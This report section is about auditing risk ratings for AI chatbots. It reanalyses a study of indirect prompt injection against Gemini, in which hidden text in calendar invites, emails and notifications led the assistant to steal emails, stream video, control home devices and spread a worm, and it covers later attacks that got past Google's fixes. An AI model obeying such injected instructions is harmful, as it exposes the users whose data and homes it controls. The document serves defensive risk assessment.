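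A new source of data can raise both likelihood and impact. If the chatbot starts to read product reviews, anyone who can post a review can try to give it instructions. If customer records start to include bank details, a thief gains more from each record, and the retailer has to revise its estimate of the cost of a breach.

After any attack, even a failed one, the analyst should find the path the attacker took and check whether it was in the tree. If the analyst finds in the logs that the chatbot followed instructions in a stranger's email and only the limit on look-ups prevented a data theft, the retailer has learned that a real attacker can complete the first step.

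## Testing whether a finished analysis holds up

A risk analysis can look convincing even if one of its ratings contains an arithmetic error or is one point from the next level. Someone else can check it by redoing the calculations, changing the scores slightly and asking other people to rate the same scenarios. A published study of Google's Gemini assistants suits this kind of check because it gives its rules and scores in enough detail to recalculate the results.

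### Fourteen threats to Gemini users

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) studies the Gemini web and mobile apps and Google Assistant. Depending on the version, these can read a user's email and calendar, control home appliances and open other apps on an Android phone. The paper's attacks use indirect prompt injection. Text hidden in a calendar invitation, email or shared file takes effect when the user asks about their meetings or messages.

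The study adapts its method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. It rates the impact on money, daily operations, safety and privacy from negligible to critical, and takes the highest of the four ratings as the overall impact. A loss under 100 dollars is minor, and one above 10,000 dollars is critical. Privacy impact is critical if the attacker gets the user's emails or can watch the user on video.

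Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, where 3 is easiest for the attacker. The table shows the scores most of the attacks get under the study's definitions, and their scores after a set of proposed controls.

| Factor | A score of 3 means | A score of 0 means | Most attacks | After controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop or phone | Tools that only specialised attackers own | 3 | 1 |
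| Expertise | A minor understanding of computers | A team of data scientists | 2 | 1 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | About once a year | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge | Public information | How the assistant works internally | 2 | 0 |
| Preparation | Less than a day | Up to a year | 3 | 0 |
| User interaction | None | The user has to supply information | 2 | 2 |
| Average | | | 2.5 | 1.17 |

An average below 0.6 is "very unlikely", below 1.2 "unlikely", below 1.8 "moderately likely" and below 2.4 "likely". Anything from 2.4 up is "very likely". A matrix then combines likelihood and impact:

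| Threats | Impact | Likelihood | Risk | Risk after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming video of the user; opening windows at home; stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email | Critical | Very likely | Critical | Medium |
| Phishing | Critical | Likely | Very high | Medium |
| Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very likely | Very high | Medium |
| Offensive messages; turning on the boiler; switching lights; locating the user | Moderate | Very likely | High | Low |
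| Spam; deleting or adding calendar events; downloading a file | Minor | Very likely | Medium | Very low |
| Disinformation | Negligible | Very likely | Low | Very low |

Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. Google then required users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improved its detection of suspicious links and strengthened its filters for malicious instructions. Google says it tested these defences by rerunning the original attacks with many variations.

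Google called the techniques "theoretical" in its statement, which seems wrong because the researchers had carried out the attacks on the live product. However, they used only their own accounts, so the study shows that the attacks were possible but contains no evidence of real victims.

### Recounting the results

The study's main result is that 73 per cent of the threats pose a high to critical risk. However, it lists four critical, two very high and four high risks, which makes 10 of 14, or 71 per cent. The discrepancy may come from video streaming, for which the table of threats gives two routes, one through the calendar and one through email. Counting these as separate threats would give 11 of 15, or 73 per cent. The difference is too small to affect any decision.

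The percentage of threats rated high or above also depends on how the analyst divides them. Turning on the boiler and switching the lights use the same method, do similar harm and get the same rating. If the analyst counted them as one threat, 9 of 13 threats (69 per cent) would rate high or above, though users would be no safer.

The rating for disinformation contains a more substantive error. The text describes its impact on safety as minor, but the table lists it as negligible. A minor impact would make disinformation a medium risk, like spam. Correcting the error would not change the number of high risks, but anyone using the uncorrected list to choose what to fix would see disinformation ranked too low.

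An auditor should also check what evidence supports each rating. The researchers carried out some attacks themselves, including opening windows, starting a boiler and streaming video. For disinformation, they relied on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They based the phishing rating on their spam test, in which the assistant showed the user a link the attacker had chosen, and the worm rating on the theft of emails, arguing that an attacker could use stolen contacts to send the same attack to more people.

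The worm is nevertheless rated "very likely", the same as the attacks they carried out. The argument for the worm is plausible, but a working one needs more steps than a single theft, and each new victim has to ask the assistant about their email. Someone should build the worm in a test environment before analysts record it in a risk register with the same confidence.

### What the likelihood score leaves out

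Thirteen of the 14 threats are rated "very likely", so impact alone determines their order, and anyone who disagrees with the ranking has to argue about impact. Phishing is rated only "likely" because the victim has to type in their details.

The likelihoods are so similar because all six factors measure how easy an attack is, and none measures motive or frequency. Nassi and colleagues describe people who might want to attack a user, including a jealous spouse, a burglar and an obsessive fan, but these descriptions don't affect the score. Sending spam and opening a stranger's windows get the same rating, even though plenty of marketers would like to send spam, few people want to open a stranger's windows, and few homes have windows that an assistant can open.

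The score also isn't tied to a time period. The retailer's "High" means at least one case a year, but "very likely" in the Gemini study could describe an attack that nobody attempts for ten years. "Ease of attack" would be a more accurate name for the column. A product team could still use it to find weaknesses, but not to estimate how many users will be harmed.

In judging how easy an attack is, the study also assumes that most people keep Google Calendar's default setting for invitations. Users can choose whether invitations appear automatically from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user responds. Under a stricter setting than the default, a stranger's invitation might never reach the calendar, though one from a colleague or spouse could.

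### Moving each score by one

A sensitivity test changes one input at a time and checks whether the conclusion changes. For most of the Gemini threats, the six likelihood scores add up to 15. Removing one point lowers the average to 2.33, which is only "likely". The four critical risks become very high and the theft of meeting details becomes high, but 10 of the 14 threats still rate high or above. That count doesn't change until the total falls to 10, when the four threats with moderate impact become medium risks. Small errors in likelihood therefore don't change the headline result.

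The share of threats rated high or above is much more sensitive to impact. If every impact rating were one level lower, the four high risks, which all have moderate impact, would become medium, leaving 6 of 14 threats (43 per cent) rated high or above. If every impact rating were one level higher, spam, calendar changes and file downloads would become high risks, raising the share to 13 of 14 (93 per cent).

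A questionable definition can skew all 14 impact ratings in the same direction, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The study counts switching a boiler or lights without permission as a moderate safety impact. A reader who considers this a minor nuisance would lower both affected threats to medium. That would leave 8 of the 14 threats (57 per cent) rated high, so the claim that most threats are high risks would still hold, but only narrowly.

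### The rating after controls

Nassi and colleagues propose five controls:

- keep the context of one agent (a part of the assistant with its own tools) separate from the others;
- check inputs and outputs with fixed rules;
- compare what the assistant does with and without the outside text;
- require the user's confirmation for operations that involve outside data;
- stop one request from setting off a chain of tools or agents.

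They argue that an attacker would then need expert knowledge of AI, a cluster of powerful processors, details of the defences and months of preparation. The new scores of 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2 average 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely".

This conclusion is fragile, because 7 is the highest total that still counts as "unlikely". One more point on any factor would make the average 1.33, or "moderately likely", and the study's matrix would then give these results:

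| Impact | Risk with a total of 7 | Risk with a total of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Medium | High |
| Moderate | Low | Medium |
| Minor | Very low | Low |
| Negligible | Very low | Very low |

Six threats would return to high. A company that refused to launch with any risk above medium could launch with a total of 7 but not with 8.

The total could easily be higher. A score of 1 for equipment means that the attacker needs a cluster of processors, but people in the contest described earlier broke published defences by trial and error, and attackers could practise on their own Gemini accounts in the same way. If a laptop were enough, equipment would score 3, the total would be 9 and the threats would be "moderately likely". The total could also be a point lower. If the user has to confirm an action, the attack no longer relies only on an everyday request, so user interaction could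 score 1 instead of 2.

The phishing scores suggest that the researchers did not score each threat separately. Before the controls, phishing scored 0 for user interaction because the victim had to supply information. Afterwards it scored 2, like every other threat, although the victim still has to type in a password. With the original 0, its total would be 5, and one more point would leave it at medium.

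The controls also differ between types of attack. The study relies on all five controls when the attacker opens other apps, but on only one, the limit on chains, when the attacker misuses the tools of the agent that read the hidden text. Both types still get the same six scores, so either the four additional controls make no difference or the scale is too coarse to show the difference they make.

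These scores are based on reasoning, because the study reports no attacks on an assistant with all five controls. They also don't describe Gemini after Google's changes. Google's confirmations resemble one of the proposals, but Google did not say in its response that it had adopted the whole set. A fair test would require an assistant with all five controls and attackers who can adapt to them.

Later attacks provide some indirect evidence. According to Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026), researchers at Miggo Security found another calendar attack that worked despite the changes Google had made after the first study. They needed only ordinary language in an invitation, so it seems that getting past Google's defences at the time did not require a cluster of processors. Google has since blocked this attack too.

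The case is weaker evidence against the five proposed controls. The Hacker News' *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026) reports that Gemini read the user's private meetings and then wrote a summary of them in a new event that the attacker could often see. Under the proposed limit on chains of actions, Gemini would have had to ask the user before creating the event, and a suspicious user might have refused.

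Nassi and colleagues had also warned that attackers might use the notifications an assistant summarises. In June 2026, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported an attack on Gemini through Android notifications. A risk register should therefore treat a rating after controls as valid only for tested attack routes.

### Whether another assessor would agree

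Two equally qualified people can score the same risk differently even if neither makes an arithmetic error. The best evidence on this comes from CVSS, which rates scores of 7.0 to 8.9 out of 10 as High and 9.0 or above as Critical. CVSS assessors choose from fixed answers to eight questions, so they should have less room to disagree than people who rate a risk in words.

Assessors disagree even when they use the same scoring system. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 CVSS users to score four known flaws each. Two of the flaws, one in Google's Chrome browser and one in the PDF reader Adobe Acrobat, let an attacker harm someone who opens malicious material. The assessors had to decide whether such an attack comes over the network or takes place locally, on the victim's machine.

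| Flaw | Network | Local | Official answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | About 70% | About 30% | Network | 0.33 |
| Acrobat | About 40% | About 60% | Local | 0.21 |

The agreement figure is Finn's coefficient, which is 1 when everyone agrees and near 0 when answers vary as much as random ones. Wunder and colleagues rate values from 0.21 to 0.40 as poor agreement.

A disputed answer matters only if it changes the rating. Suppose analysts disagree about whether a flaw can be exploited over the network or only locally. The flaw is easy to exploit, needs no special privileges, requires the victim to do something, and has a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its CVSS score is 8.8 if the attack comes over the network and 7.8 if it is local, both High. If its effects also reach beyond the vulnerable component, the scores are 9.6 and 8.6, so the network attack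 is rated Critical and the local one High.

Whether the effects reach that far is one of the questions the assessors answered inconsistently, and the scorers of EchoLeak also disagreed about it.

People also disagree with their own earlier scores. Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of them gave a different severity rating. The share of individual ratings that changed may be much smaller. If changing at least one of four ratings makes a person count as inconsistent, and each rating is equally likely to change independently of the others, then about one rating in four changing would produce that figure.

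The study may exaggerate disagreement because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experts had already called difficult. It may also understate disagreement because they left out the questions that depend most on context, including how much damage a flaw does. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge impact, but made that complaint no more than nine times about any of the three questions in the study. Ratings of a chatbot's impact depend heavily on that context.

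Using more experienced assessors may not solve the problem. Wunder and colleagues found that accuracy depended more on properties of CVSS, such as questions with ambiguous answers, than on work experience or knowledge of the CVSS documentation. About 30 per cent of the participants had never read it. Most users seem aware of the weakness, since 85 per cent found CVSS inconsistent. Even so, 80 per cent found it useful.

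Taking a majority vote among assessors may help only a little. If each assessor has a 60 per cent chance of giving the official answer, as with Acrobat, a majority of three independent assessors gives it about 65 per cent of the time. Clarifying the definition could help more than adding two assessors.

### What people mean by "likely"

A team can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, wrote in a 1964 essay that his colleagues had agreed to call an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

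Published scales can differ as much as individuals. Suppose an attack on the retailer's chatbot takes a laptop, an afternoon and modest skill, but attackers have so little reason to try it that the retailer expects one successful case in five years. The scales in this report would describe it as follows:

| Scale | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini study | Very likely | The attack is easy |
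| New Zealand government | Almost certain | An attacker needs no specialist skills |
| Retailer | Moderate | The chance in a year is about 18 per cent |
| NIST's scale for accidents | Low | It happens less than once a year but more than once in ten years |

NIST intends its scale for accidents and so would not apply it to this attack, but a manager who sees only the word "low" wouldn't know that. The ratings look like a disagreement about the attack, although everyone could accept the same facts.

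Assessors can check their wording by writing a probability and a time period beside each rating before they compare notes. Two assessors who both write "likely" still disagree if one means 30 per cent a year and the other means 90 per cent, while those who write "likely" and "possible" agree if both mean 40 per cent a year.

### Where DREAD leaves room for judgement

DREAD is more open to disagreement than CVSS. In its usual form, assessors score each of the five factors from 1 to 10 and add up the scores. The method doesn't define the difference between a 6 and a 7, so each team has to write its own definitions, which may differ from another team's.

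Addition causes trouble even when everyone agrees on the scores, because high scores for ease can make up for a lack of damage:

| Factor | A trick that puts a spelling mistake in the chatbot's greeting | Theft of customer records |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | 1 | 10 |
| Reproducibility | 10 | 6 |
| Exploitability | 10 | 5 |
| Affected users | 10 | 10 |
| Discoverability | 10 | 7 |
| Total | 41 | 38 |

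Reproducibility, exploitability and discoverability all measure some kind of ease, so ease accounts for up to 30 of the 50 points. None of these three measures whether anyone wants to carry out the attack, and neither do the six factors in the Gemini study.

Discoverability is the hardest factor to defend. A hard-to-find flaw may score 2 today and 10 tomorrow if someone posts it online. A cautious team can give every threat a 10, but then the factor no longer helps rank them.

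Teams also adapt DREAD, which makes their results hard to compare. For example, Tete used only three of the five factors for the doctor's assistant. Anyone reusing a DREAD score needs to know which factors the team kept, what each level meant and how the team combined the factors.

### Fifty-six attacks that score alike

Whether these systems suit language models at all is a separate question. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, collected 56 attacks, eight for each of seven types:

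- jailbreaks by attackers who can inspect the model's internals;
- jailbreaks by attackers who can't;
- prompt injection;
- evasion, which uses altered input to mislead a model;
- inference, which finds out whether particular data was in the training set;
- extraction, which copies a model;
- poisoning and backdoors.

Mansour Bahar and Wazan had three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 90B and Perplexity AI, score each attack with DREAD, CVSS, the OWASP Risk Rating Methodology and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a decision tree to prioritize fixes. They then averaged the results for each factor, rounded them and reviewed the models' reasoning.

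Scores varied little between attacks. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that many of the factors, especially those with fixed answers as in CVSS, are inadequate for attacks on language models. More general factors separated the attacks better.

They measured variation for DREAD and OWASP with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. For CVSS and SSVC, which use categories, they used entropy. Entropy is zero if all 56 attacks get the same answer, and one bit if half get one answer and half get another.

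Low variation would make it harder for a team to choose between the attacks, but it doesn't by itself prove that a scoring system is invalid, because the attacks may really be alike. For example, most attackers reach a chatbot over a network, so nearly every attack should get the same answer to the CVSS question about where the attack comes from, and the entropy would be close to zero even though the answers were right. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also favoured attacks from recent research or practical demonstrations, which may have made their collection more uniform than attacks in general.

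The coefficient of variation can mislead because it depends on the average score as well as the spread. Scores of 1, 2 and 3 have a coefficient of about 41 per cent, while scores of 7, 8 and 9, which are just as far apart, have one of only about 10 per cent. A factor on which most attacks score high will therefore seem to vary less.

Averaging can also hide differences between the models' scores. If the three models score one attack 3, 6 and 9 and another 6, 6 and 6, both attacks average 6, even though the scores for the first vary widely. An auditor would want to see the individual scores.

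Context may matter even more. An attack in a research paper comes without a customer database or refund tool, so an assessor has little reason to rate one injection's impact above another's. The same attacks might get very different scores if the assessor rated them for the retailer's support chatbot and then for its public page. Similar scores for attacks rated outside a deployment could mean that the assessor lacked facts any real deployment would supply.

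Mansour Bahar and Wazan tested their method on nine older flaws that already had published scores. The language models' combined scores matched every CVSS answer for seven of the flaws, but every SSVC answer for only one. Overall, they matched 27 of the 36 SSVC answers. Mansour Bahar and Wazan attribute the differences mainly to changes in technology since the original assessments, and mention two flaws that attackers no longer exploit as actively. The drop in exploitation could explain two of the nine SSVC differences, but the other seven concern different factors.

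The good match with CVSS is also limited evidence that the models can score flaws well, because the flaws date from 2014 to 2019 and the models may have seen the published scores in their training data. Unpublished flaws, scored separately by people and models, would make a better test. The reviewers should also have given their own scores before reading the models' reasoning, since a plausible explanation can lead a reader to accept a score they would not have chosen.

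The study's stronger argument is that CVSS is poorly suited to some of the harm jailbreaks cause, because it rates impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability. A jailbreak that makes a model give dangerous advice may leave every file and server intact. This is a reason to doubt CVSS for jailbreaks whether or not the scores vary.

To test whether the scores are valid, someone would have to compare them with an outcome. If attacks with higher exploitability scores succeeded more often against the same chatbot, the scores would be informative even if they were close together. Wide variation would not show that the scores are valid, since random numbers also vary widely.

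### Auditing the retailer's register

The retailer can check its own analysis in four steps, preferably with someone in charge who didn't write it.

1. Trace each rating to its evidence.
2. Move each score by one and see which decisions change.
3. Have a second team rate the scenarios without seeing the first ratings.
4. Compare the ratings with test results and incidents.

Tracing begins with redoing the arithmetic. The auditor then marks each input as measured, documented or guessed. For record theft, the result might look like this:

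| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails that extract a record | 1 per cent | Measured, but only for the attacks in the test |
| Records the chatbot can reach | 400,000 | Documented, if the database administrator has confirmed it |
| Serious campaigns | One every two to three years | Guessed |
| Cost of notices and calls | 2 euros per customer | Guessed |

The auditor then moves each band by one:

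| Scenario | Score now | Likelihood down | Likelihood up | Impact down | Impact up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record theft | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 | Already at the top |
| Cost run-up | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Refund fraud | 3 | 2 | Already at the top | Already at the bottom | 6 |
| Mistaken refund | 3 | 2 | Already at the top | Already at the bottom | 6 |

Some changes are more plausible than others. Refund fraud would need at least 1,000 full refunds a year to reach Moderate impact, but record theft could fall to Low likelihood much more easily. If serious campaigns came once every five years and 40 per cent succeeded, the retailer would expect 0.08 thefts a year. The score for record theft would then drop from 6 to 3, and a company that launches only when no risk is above moderate could launch without restricting the record look-ups.

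The decision therefore depends on a guess about how often attackers try. The retailer would learn more from searching its old emails for hidden instructions than from refining the 2-euro estimate. If it can't settle the question, whoever decides on the launch should know that either rating would be reasonable.

The second team should get the system description, the scenarios, the band definitions and the test results, but not the first team's ratings or reasons. Each member writes down a rating and a number before any discussion. The auditor keeps these originals, since people often shift their ratings towards the most confident speaker's during discussion.

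Simple percentages of agreement can be flattering. Suppose two teams rate 20 scenarios and agree on 14, or 70 per cent. If each team rated 12 High, 6 Moderate and 2 Low, they would agree on 46 per cent by chance (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.70 − 0.46) ÷ 0.54, or about 0.44, so the teams achieved less than half of the possible agreement beyond chance. The retailer has only four scenarios, too few for a meaningful kappa, so its auditor should compare the reasons behind the ratings instead. If the teams read a band differently, the band needs a better definition. If they assumed different facts, for instance about whether the refund limit applies per order, an engineer can check which is right. Even when the teams agree, both may have copied the same wrong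 assumption from the system description.

Before comparing the ratings with incidents, the analyst should write down what would count against each one. Refund fraud is estimated at six cases a year. If a thorough audit of a year's refunds found none, that estimate would almost certainly be too high, because an average of six would produce a year with no cases only about once in 400 years. The High rating could still be right, because it starts at one case a year, and at that average more than a third of years would have no cases. A single record theft would not prove the Moderate rating wrong, but two in the same year would be a strong reason to raise it.

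## Comparing the ratings with quantitative estimates

In the retailer's matrix, record theft scores 6 and refund fraud scores 3, but to decide how much to spend on either, the retailer needs an estimate of each risk in euros a year. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), which the FAIR Institute promotes, is a well-established way to produce one.

### How FAIR builds an estimate

FAIR starts from a defined scenario, as the retailer's register does. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026), which builds on FAIR, describes its two main components as the frequency of loss events and their monetary impact. The frequency in turn depends on how often someone attacks and how susceptible the organisation is. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

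expected loss per year = attempts per year × chance that each succeeds × loss per success

*MAGIC* (2022), a method for assessing how often cyber incidents occur, explains that FAIR calculates the size of a loss by adding the losses from the event itself to those from other people's reactions to it. For the retailer, the cost of investigating a breach is the first kind and a regulator's fine is the second. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) applies FAIR to AI systems and points out that their resistance to attack depends on both ordinary security controls and the model's robustness. The retailer's limit on record look-ups would be an ordinary control, while the model's refusal to obey a stranger's email is a matter of robustness.

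The analyst answered much the same questions with Low, Moderate and High, but in FAIR the answers have units, so multiplying them gives an amount of money.

### Two scenarios in euros

Suppose the retailer's finance team, which has to pay for any controls, makes its own estimates.

| | Refund fraud | Record theft |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1,200 | 10 |
| Chance that each succeeds | 20% | 5% |
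| Result | 240 frauds a year | 40% chance of a theft in the year |
| Loss each time | 50 euros | 2 million euros |
| Expected loss a year | 12,000 euros | About 800,000 euros |
| Matrix score | 3 | 6 |

The expected losses differ about 67-fold, while one score is only twice the other.

The 40 per cent comes from the repeated-attempt formula, which again assumes that attempts are independent. The finance team counts at most one large theft a year, because a second thief would mostly take records that had already leaked. If every success cost the full 2 million euros, the expected loss would be 1 million.

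The finance team's inputs for record theft are compatible with the register. The register's rating is based on a rare, persistent attacker who sends 100 emails, while the team assumes that ten outsiders a year each send about five and give up. At the measured rate of 1 per cent per email, each outsider has a 5 per cent chance of success. The team's figure of 2 million euros is the register's worst case of 900,000 plus 1.1 million for fines, compensation and lost sales, which the register left out.

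The finance team's estimate for refund fraud is 12,000 euros, 40 times the analyst's 300 euros, because the team assumes ten times as many attempts and four times the success rate. Both estimates are still rated High for likelihood and Low for impact. If the two sides had compared only these ratings, they would have agreed without noticing the difference.

If a filter lowers the success rate for record theft from 5 per cent to 1 per cent per attempt, the chance of a theft in the year drops to 9.6 per cent and the expected loss to about 191,000 euros. Because 9.6 per cent is just under the lower limit for Moderate, likelihood becomes Low and the matrix score falls to 3. Refund fraud has the same score, although the expected loss from record theft is still 16 times as large. With a success rate of 1.05 per cent, the score for record theft would have stayed at 6.

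### Ranges instead of single values

All these inputs are uncertain, so FAIR analysts usually enter ranges. *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, for instance, uses a minimum of 1 attack a year, a most likely value of 5 and a maximum of 10. A simple way to see which input matters most is to change one at a time and keep the others at their middle values:

| Input for record theft | Low | Middle | High | Expected loss at low | Expected loss at high |
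|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 3 | 10 | 30 | 285,000 euros | 1.6 million euros |
| Success per attempt | 1% | 5% | 20% | 191,000 euros | 1.8 million euros |
| Loss per theft | 140,000 euros | 2 million euros | 8 million euros | 56,000 euros | 3.2 million euros |

The size of the loss has the largest effect on the estimate. Its low value is the cost of a theft that staff stop at 20,000 records, and its high value allows for a heavy fine. In the earlier audit, the number of serious campaigns had the largest effect instead, because the matrix score doesn't change when a loss rises from 2 million to 8 million euros.

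Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation to vary all the inputs together. A computer picks a value for each input from its range, works out the loss for one imaginary year, and repeats this thousands of times. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (2024) does this for AI systems with a tool called ThreatFinderAI. Experts give a range for the loss and another for the number of events, and say how confident they are in each. The tool assumes very large losses are possible but rare, and draws the number of events from a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events.

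A small version needs no computer. Let each of the three inputs take its low value with a probability of 25 per cent, its middle value with 50 per cent and its high value with 25 per cent. That makes 27 combinations, which together give these results:

| Loss from record theft in the year | Chance of losing at least this much |
|---|---|
| 140,000 euros | 45% |
| 2 million euros | 34% |
| 8 million euros | 11% |

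A graph of such a table is called a loss exceedance curve. It is more useful than an average for choosing an insurance limit, because it shows how often a loss would exceed that limit.

The expected loss is now about 1.4 million euros instead of 800,000, even though the middle values are the same. This is mainly because the high loss is much further from the middle than the low one, which raises the average loss per theft from 2 million to 3 million euros. Using only the "most likely" values will often understate the expected loss for the same reason.

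Readers of simulation results also need to know which average is reported. ThreatFinderAI labels the value at a probability of 0.5 the "expected loss". If that means the median loss across the simulated years, it would be zero for record theft, because 55 per cent of years have no theft.

The expected loss from record theft is very uncertain, but it is very likely to be higher than the 12,000 euros for refund fraud. Only one of the 27 combinations puts it lower, and that combination has a probability of 1 in 64.

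### A decision that the matrix could not settle

The finance team can now compare the filter's price with what it saves. If the filter costs 60,000 euros a year, it is clearly worth buying at the middle values, where it removes about 611,000 euros of expected loss. If a theft would cost only 140,000 euros, the filter would save about 43,000 euros, which is less than its price. It pays for itself if the average theft costs more than about 196,000 euros, so the team only has to judge whether the loss is above that figure, not whether it is 2 million or 8 million.

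The order of purchases also matters. Limiting look-ups first would reduce the cost of each successful attack to about 10,000 euros. Each success would then be a separate loss, so ten attempts a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, give an expected annual loss of 5,000 euros. Adding the filter would save another 4,000 euros a year, far less than its price. The matrix scores are similar, at 3 with the filter alone and 2 with the limit alone, but the remaining expected annual losses are 191,000 and 5,000 euros respectively.

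### Scores that look like measurements

Several methods attach numbers to language-model risk without estimating a yearly loss. The operational-risk metric of Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues begins with real tests. An automated scanner called Garak sends a chatbot many prompts and records the share that produce a failure, such as false information or a scam message. The metric then multiplies each failure rate by a weight for how hard the failure was to induce:

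| How the failure came about | Weight |
|---|---|
| The chatbot failed without provocation | 1.1 |
| The user simply asked for the bad output | 0.77 |
| The user needed an advanced technique such as prompt injection | 0.44 |

Further multipliers reflect the operator's industry and, for some harms, the users' ages. The results are three scores from 0 to 10, for harm to the operator, users and third parties.

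Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues tried the metric on a chatbot that answers questions about a university's rules, using three small, older models. With Llama 2 and a protective prompt, the chatbot wrote scam messages in 96 per cent of tests when simply asked and in 89 per cent with an advanced technique. The weighted sum is 0.96 × 0.77 + 0.89 × 0.44, or about 1.13. The published score for harm to third parties is 2.9 out of 10, which implies an industry multiplier of about 0.26 for education. With a multiplier of 1, the same results would have received the maximum score of 10.

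A score of 2.9 is low on the metric's scale, although the paper's discussion describes the level of scam and malware generation as critical. The industry multiplier comes from the cost of data breaches and the number of AI policies in each sector. These figures may help estimate the harm to a university, but a scam message does its victim the same harm whether it came from a university's chatbot or a hospital's.

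The weights for difficulty are also open to question. Pinacho-Davidson and colleagues justify them partly on the grounds that a user who tricks a chatbot shares responsibility for the result. In record theft, however, the attacker tricks the chatbot and other customers suffer. With these weights, the theft would count for 0.44 and a mistaken refund for 1.1, before taking into account the money involved. The metric also leaves out excessive agency, so it is better suited to a chatbot that only answers questions than to one that pays refunds. Two of its formulas also need checking before reuse, because they take the lowest of the component risks where the text describes taking the highest.

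Maloyan uses a simpler formula, which calculates risk by multiplying an attack's chance of success by the severity of the result. The attack success rate can serve as the chance of success, and severity can be measured in points or money. If the retailer uses money, a 5 per cent chance of losing 2 million euros is an expected loss of 100,000 euros per attempt. To estimate its yearly loss, the retailer also needs to know how many attempts to expect. If it uses points, a 5 per cent chance and a severity of 9 give a risk of 0.45, which can help rank attacks but has no meaning outside the scale.

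OWASP is developing AIVSS, a scoring system for AI agents, and released version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). According to the security company Spektion, AIVSS combines the CVSS score of a published software flaw with a score for the agent's own risk, a threat multiplier and a mitigation factor. Including the agent's abilities improves on CVSS alone. But record theft at the retailer comes from a combination of permissions, for which there may be no published flaw, so the analyst might have to supply the starting score as well. OWASP's document includes a caveat about ordinal and interval scales (an interval scale has equal steps). An AIVSS score should therefore not be used in a budget as if it were a probability or a loss.

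One way to tell a measurement from a score is to ask what could prove it wrong:

| Number | What it is | What could prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent of test emails extract a record | A measured proportion | Repeating the test with more emails |
| 2.9 out of 10 for harm to third parties | A measured failure rate multiplied by chosen weights | New tests could correct the failure rate, but no test could correct the weights |
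| 6 in the retailer's matrix | A label for two bands | Incidents or losses outside those bands |
| 800,000 euros a year | An amount calculated largely from guesses | Several years of attacks and losses |

The last row has proper units but much weaker evidence than the first, so an estimate in euros can be quantitative without being well measured.

### Models of AI-enabled crime

The AI safety organisation SaferAI has done more than most to quantify AI risk. Its models cover criminals who use AI as a tool, so their results don't apply to attacks on a support chatbot, but the method could. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) divides each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that all the steps succeed, and the damage. Experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their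 confidence in that range. They estimate alone first, then discuss and revise their answers. A simulation combines the estimates.

The researchers tested one reviewer by secretly changing three of the twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This suggests that an expert can spot a badly wrong number when it comes with written reasoning, but the test was very small, with only one reviewer, and the other nine numbers could still be wrong even though he didn't object to them.

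*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, including phishing and ransomware, to estimate how much AI would raise the expected yearly damage. Nine human experts gave estimates for one ransomware scenario, and language models acting as experts gave estimates for all nine scenarios.

In the scenario that both human experts and language models assessed, the models' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the experts' on average. The models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Such differences compound when the estimates are multiplied. If the estimates of attackers, attempts and damage were each 70 per cent too low, the total would be about 97 per cent too low. The experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten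 times the models' estimate.

The human experts also disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, which can't go above 100 per cent. In the retailer's example, likewise, the loss per theft had the widest range. But across the nine scenarios no single factor explained most of the uncertainty, so a company's largest doubt may not be about the size of the loss.

For two of the scenarios, the models estimated that the AI of the time would reduce the damage. One explanation was that the simulated experts predicted AI tools would hinder the attackers. Another was that they gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the average. A difference in how ranges are drawn can therefore look like a difference in risk. The researchers describe their results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026),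 which also studies language models as estimators, still calls quantitative modelling of AI risk "emerging".

### What numbers add

Disagreements are easier to see with even rough numbers, as the 40-fold difference over refund fraud shows. Numbers also allow a threshold that means the same thing to everyone. The methodology paper cites US aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. The retailer could likewise decide to launch only if the chance of losing 5 million euros or more in a year is below 5 per cent. That chance is 11 per cent on the finance team's ranges, so the retailer would have to limit look-ups before launching.

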